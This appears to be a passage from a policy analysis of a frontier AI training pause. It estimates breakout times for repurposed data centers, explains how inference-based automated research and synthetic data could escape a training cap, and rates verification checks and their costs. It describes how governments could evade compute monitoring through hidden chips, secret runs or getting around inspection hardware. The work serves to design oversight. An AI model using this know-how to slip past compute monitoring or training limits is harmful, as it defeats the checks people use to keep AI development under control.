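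Chip buyers and chipmakers have taken opposite sides on policy before. In 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed it. Microsoft supported it publicly, and Amazon reportedly did so privately, since both would have had priority for scarce chips. Congress left the measure out of that year's defense bill. A training limit could also divide buyers and chipmakers, since repurposed chips would compete with Nvidia's new ones.

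AI developers disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Neither effort was about a training limit, and a developer gives up much less by supporting safeguards in general than by supporting a rule that would stop its next model. Continued inference would help developers survive such a rule but would give them little reason to support it.

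Local governments and utilities care more about whether a site is busy than about what it computes. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, gets over a third of its general revenue from them. Much of that comes from a tax on computer equipment, based on a share of the purchase price that shrinks each year. Falling rents wouldn't immediately reduce this revenue, but it would dwindle if owners stopped buying new chips. Utilities also worry about empty sites. Since 2025, AEP Ohio has required large new data centers to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85 percent of the electricity capacity they sign up for, even if they use less.

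Many residents oppose data centers. Eagan, Minnesota, stopped new and expanded data centers for a year in February 2026, and MPR News' *Lawsuit filed against city of Eagan over one-year data center moratorium* (2026) reports that an owner is suing the city. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes a bill that Sanders introduced in March to halt construction nationally. People who object to the noise, water use or electricity bills would gain nothing from a rule that kept every site running at full power. Repurposing could therefore placate the landlords but drive away some of the most motivated potential supporters of a training limit.

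## Could the repurposed data centers undermine the restraint?

Repurposed data centers could undermine a restraint on frontier training, because chips that move easily to inference can move back just as easily. DeepSeek switched its chips between training and inference every day. The flexibility that limits owners' losses under a restraint therefore also makes the restraint cheaper to break. A site with 100,000 H100s could repeat the largest training runs of 2025 in about two months. Even a site that never returned to training could help build better models, since AI systems now do some AI research. Inspections could reduce both risks, but several of the checks don't exist yet, and some would reduce the income that repurposing is supposed to protect.

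### How long would a breakout take?

Breakout is a quick return of permitted data centers to forbidden training. How long it takes depends mainly on the size of the run and the number of chips:

**time = FLOP in the run ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second from each chip)**

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 reaches half of its top 8-bit speed, which is about 10^15 useful operations a second. The largest training runs of 2025 took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so for a site with 100,000 H100s:

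**5 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15) = 5 million seconds ≈ 58 days**

| Size of run | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 250,000 (about the size of Colossus 1) | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (PauseAI's limit) | 28 hours | 11 hours | 3 hours |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (largest runs of 2025) | 58 days | 23 days | 6 days |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP (ten times larger) | 19 months | 8 months | 58 days |

These times assume that everything goes well. If the chips ran at 11 percent of their theoretical speed, as xAI's reportedly did, the 58 days would become about 260. The site would also need its fast network intact, a supply of training data and engineers who knew how to manage a large run.

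Repeating an old run would only produce a model about as good as one that already exists. A government that broke out would want something better, which would take a bigger run or better methods. But it could start by training today's models further. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes setting the limit on AI development by how long a breakout would take, instead of by the number of chips or FLOP.

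A country without existing sites would first have to build one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that the fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, and that the fastest planned gigawatt site should take 12 months. It recommends that countries give four months' notice before leaving an agreement, so that the others have time to react if an outsider starts building. But a member country with 100,000 H100s already serving users could finish the 58-day training run halfway through its notice period if it ignored the rules and started at once.

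In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models whether other countries could respond in time if one secretly resumed training. In Gan's model, two countries pause, one of them six months behind the other. If the country behind secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. That is longer than its six-month lag because it had been copying much of its progress from the leader, and the closer it gets, the less there is to copy. The model assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a country that starts cheating after one year needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7.

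Inspectors wouldn't have to catch every violation to discourage cheating. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if the agreement collapses into a race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches:

**(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%**

As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance of detection at 32 percent, which costs more. In Gan's example, after 18.9 months the cost exceeds what the countries gain from the agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would never be worth joining. The payoffs and costs are assumptions, so these figures are only illustrations. A 32 percent chance of detection is also little reassurance if the danger is extinction, because a country that cheated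 anyway would escape detection about two times in three.

### When running a model helps to build the next one

A rule that permits inference but forbids training works best if the two are separate, and they are becoming less so. OpenAI's researchers already hand much of their work to AI agents, which run on inference. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that AI systems might design and train their own successors within two years, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The following month, the think tank IFP reports, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

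An AI agent doing research is running inference, so a ban on large training runs would not stop it. The experiments it designs may also be small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher et al., 2026) cites an analysis which found that developers needed less than eight H100s' worth of computing power for about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A site with 100,000 H100s could run more than 12,000 experiments of that size at once. Closing the large sites would not fully solve this problem, because eight H100s are also few enough to escape the monitoring that the paper proposes. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, which are easier to detect.

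A ban on experiments would slow automated research considerably, if inspectors could enforce it. Dean (2025) predicted in *Compute Forecast* that a leading developer in 2027 would use 35 percent of its compute for experiments, 20 percent for generating training data, and 5 to 10 percent for running the AI researchers themselves. But the last two uses are inference, and an inspector might easily mistake them for ordinary business.

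To generate training data, a developer has an existing model write problems, solutions and explanations for a later model to learn from. At the speed LMSYS measured for DeepSeek-V3, with half the servers reading prompts and half writing, a site with 100,000 H100s could produce:

**6,250 servers × 22,300 tokens a second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 12 trillion tokens a day**

The site could generate nearly as much text every day as the approximately 15 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V3. Most of it would probably be repetitive or wrong, and a developer would have to select the useful part. Still, a company could spend a two-year pause preparing excellent data and start training on it the day the pause ended.

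Reinforcement learning is harder still to classify. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. The attempts are inference, and only the adjustment changes the model. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on it takes about six, so the attempts account for a quarter of the arithmetic if the developer uses all of them. They take up much more of the chips' time, because writing uses a chip's arithmetic so inefficiently. If the chips run at 5 percent of their top speed while writing and 40 percent while training, the share of time spent running the model is:

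**(2 ÷ 5%) ÷ (2 ÷ 5% + 6 ÷ 40%) ≈ 73%**

A cap must specify which of these operations count. If the developer keeps only the best quarter of the attempts, generating all of them takes eight operations for every six used for adjustment, so a cap that counted only the adjustment would miss more than half of the work. If the cap also counted the attempts, inspectors would have to know what the company planned to do with its conversations with paying customers, because a conversation can become training material if someone scores it later.

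Scher and colleagues' draft treaty defines a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning, but doesn't specify how to count the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. The draft also wouldn't restrict research into methods that don't change the parameters, such as better prompts. Developers could therefore keep making existing models more useful, which would benefit data center owners but also make those models better at AI research.

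Scher and colleagues are probably right that new training is easier to detect than dangerous inference. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips working closely together for weeks or months, and leaves physical signs. Dangerous inference may look exactly like safe inference unless someone reads the model's output. Scher and colleagues add that the checks will become harder and more expensive the longer AI improves before an agreement, and might become impossible.

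Companies could screen what their models write. Many developers already use automatic filters to catch requests for help with biological weapons, and Scher thinks adding AI research to the forbidden topics would be fairly easy. Proving to outside inspectors that the filter covers everything would be much harder. Governments could also let chips run only approved models, though nobody can yet reliably show that a model is incapable of AI research. The closest precedent Scher finds is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which has a poor record.

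### More chips every year

If the world's stock of AI compute tripled each year, as it did in 2025, a two-year pause would end with nine times as much:

**3 × 3 = 9**

A training run that took 58 days at the start of the pause would take about six days at the end, on the same share of the world's chips. If research into better training methods also continued and cut the FLOP needed by a factor of three each year, the combined effect would be like having 81 times the original computing power.

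Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* applies this worry to the AI Futures Project's plan, under which computing power would increase about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make AI about five times faster at improving itself. If the deal collapsed, a process that would have taken a year without the extra chips would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

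Under the plan, each side could respond by destroying the other's new data centers, but Forethought doubts that either would. A government that destroyed its rival's data centers would expect to lose its own, so the fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here protect the cheater. To prevent quick rebuilding, the government would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy. Forethought would rather halt hardware growth first and let AI improve slowly through better software, because governments can allow more chips later but would find it very hard to get rid of chips they already had. The drawback is that better software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does.

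A larger chip stock doesn't always make a pause more dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that pauses while its computing power grows and then catches up quickly. The developer spends more time at the capability level where it paused but less time at later levels, which may be riskier. In the model, an early pause reduces total risk even if nobody learns anything from it, but a pause that starts after month 12.8 of the development period increases total risk. The result assumes that danger rises in proportion to the speed of progress. If very fast progress is disproportionately dangerous, the harm from catching up quickly could exceed the benefit of the pause.

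Governments could deal with the extra chips by limiting either chip production or how quickly training resumes. Scher and colleagues' draft would allow limits on production. Suppose the world has 100 chips and a fifth of them wear out each year. If the stock triples in a year, factories make 220 chips, 200 to expand the stock and 20 as replacements. If governments allow only replacements, factories make 20, and their sales are 91 percent lower.

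Chipmakers would lose most of their business, but owners of existing data centers might profit. If demand for inference kept growing while the number of chips stayed the same, rents would rise, possibly above their level before the training ban. Customers would pay more, and companies with unfinished sites and no chips to put in them would lose money.

A slow restart would cost AI developers more than it would cost data center owners. Finke suggests raising the limit on training in steps. If the limit doubled every six months, developers would need about 19 months to make full use of nine times as much computing power. During that time, owners could keep renting out their chips for inference, while developers would wait longer for profits from better models. In McCluskey's model of a two-year pause, slower progress afterwards was one of the main reasons share prices fell so far.

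A slow restart also works only if the agreement survives, because a country that broke it would ignore the schedule. A limit on chip production would still help in that case, since the extra chips wouldn't exist.

### How could inspectors check a site?

The simplest check is to count the chips. Scher and colleagues' draft would require each country to list the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of its AI chips, and to update the list every 90 days. Owners would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

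Big sites are easy to find. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* estimates that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that countries could declare. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The other 1.5 percent of the stock at the end of 2025 would be 300,000 H100-equivalents, more than Colossus 1 has, though they would probably be scattered over many places. These hidden chips would be a problem even if every declared data center closed.

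A list of chips doesn't show how they are being used. Inspectors and cameras on site could confirm that chips stayed in place and that any chips meant to be off were off. Some industries already have resident inspectors, including two at every commercial nuclear plant in the United States. But an inspector can't see whether a server is being used to train a model or to answer users' questions.

Slow links between groups of chips could prevent most large training runs without anyone looking at the work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. At LMSYS's speeds, the text going in and out of such a group would come to about 2.4 million bytes a second, at four bytes per token. To train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 across several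 groups, each would have to share about 1.3 trillion bytes of adjustments after every round of calculation:

**1.3 trillion ÷ 2.4 million ≈ 540,000 seconds ≈ 6 days**

A training run takes many thousands of rounds, so training over slow links would be hopeless. But developers are finding ways to train with less communication, which would weaken this limit. Slow links also wouldn't prevent a run small enough for one group. A group of 128 H100s would need more than 120 years for 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but only three months for the 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow.

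For smaller runs, inspectors would need to check the work itself. The owner could keep a record of every job, and the inspectors could rerun a random sample on computers they trusted and compare the results. They would also check that the declared jobs accounted for the chips' full capacity. How much unexplained work they could tolerate depends on the cap. The table shows the share of one year's capacity that a forbidden run would take at a site with 100,000 H100s, and the number of samples needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

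| Limit on a training run | Share of the site's yearly capacity | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.03% | About 9,500 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.3% | About 940 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 16% | 18 |

The calculation assumes that all jobs are the same size and that inspectors recognize every false one they repeat, but rounding can make the same job give slightly different results each time. A strict cap is safer than a loose one if it works, but it is much harder to verify. Even 9,500 short samples would need very little computing power, but both countries would have to trust the computers that repeated the work, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order." The samples might also contain trade secrets or customers' private conversations.

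Chips, or devices attached to them, could produce the records automatically. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes receipts that would let a developer prove that none of its jobs belonged to a forbidden run, without revealing what the jobs were.

### Which checks are ready?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews and identifies six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Governments could start with the three that need little preparation: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Nobody knows how well these would work against a determined government. The other three rely on features inside the chips, devices that read the network traffic, or sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around these until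 engineers have done substantial further work.

| Check | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers, inspectors and cameras | Declared chips are in place, or switched off | Usable now, with access to the site |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Secret projects and false declarations | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Slow links between groups of chips | The groups can't train a large model together | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
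| Repeating samples of declared work | The records are accurate | Needs trusted computers and more research |
| Devices attached to existing chips | Actual work matches declared work | Under two years to design and test one version |
| Secure features inside chips | Chips report their own work truthfully | Two to five years |
| Screening what models write | Models aren't doing forbidden research | Companies do it, but can't yet prove it to inspectors |

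The estimate for attached devices comes from Scher and Thiergart, who wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they examined would take years to develop. Scher and colleagues use the two-to-five-year estimate for secure chips. In 2025, they said they knew of no significant progress since that estimate was published more than a year earlier. In 2026, Scher still listed checks on chip use among the methods that first need significant research. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and has recommended grants for this work, is more optimistic. He expects the monitoring technology sought by the AI Futures Project to be ready in one or two years.

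*Beyond Training* (2026) rates 20 ways of governing inference, and its evidence is the features that AI companies already sell. Tracking which data center served a request is ready to use, but it can only show inspectors where a model ran. Fairly soon, a secure part of the chip could confirm that inference ran inside it. Mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer still needs research.

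Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. The first round of verification hardware for the AI Futures Project's plan might cost several billion dollars, less than Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. In an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, urges hardware engineers to start work on monitoring devices and kits that would restrict existing chips to inference. IFP recommends that the US government begin preparing verification measures with China now.

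### What would the safeguards cost the owner?

The data center from the earlier example was worth 100 before a training ban. After the ban, it earned 24 a year in rent, cost 5 a year to run and had four years left, so it was worth 76. The table starts from 76 and adds one safeguard at a time.

| Safeguard | Assumed effect on the owner | Value of the site |
|---|---|---|
| Training ban alone | None | 76 |
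| Inspectors on site | Running costs rise by 3% | 75 |
| Repeating 1% of jobs | 1% less capacity to rent out | 75 |
| Slow links between groups | A tenth of the rent disappears | 66 |
| Screening what models write | A sixth of the chips do the screening | 60 |
| Chips off until checks are ready | No income in the first year | 57 |

Inspectors are cheap compared with the hardware. A hundred inspectors paid $300,000 each would cost $30 million a year, about 3 percent of the running costs of a one-gigawatt site.

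Slow links would hardly affect customers who only need text, but the site would probably lose customers who work with images and video, because one image can take as many bytes as a long book. Losing them might cost the owner perhaps a tenth of the rent, though that figure is a guess. If the links stayed slow after the pause ended, the owner would also miss out on customers who train models, who pay more.

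The figure for screening is based on OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used for inference. A strict filter could lose operators more money than the monitoring costs, because it would turn away legitimate customers. Coding is one of the most profitable uses of AI, and a filter could easily mistake an ordinary program, such as one that trains a small model to predict sales, for an AI experiment.

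With all of these safeguards except the year-long shutdown, the site would be worth about 51, so those safeguards would cost the owner 25, slightly more than the training ban itself. Adding the shutdown would lower the site's value to 38.

These figures assume that rents stay the same, but if every site had to use a sixth of its chips for screening, fewer would be left to rent and rents would rise. If the elasticity of demand were 1, they would rise by a fifth, which would restore the owners' income and leave customers paying for the screening. An owner whose chips were still switched off would gain nothing from the higher rents.
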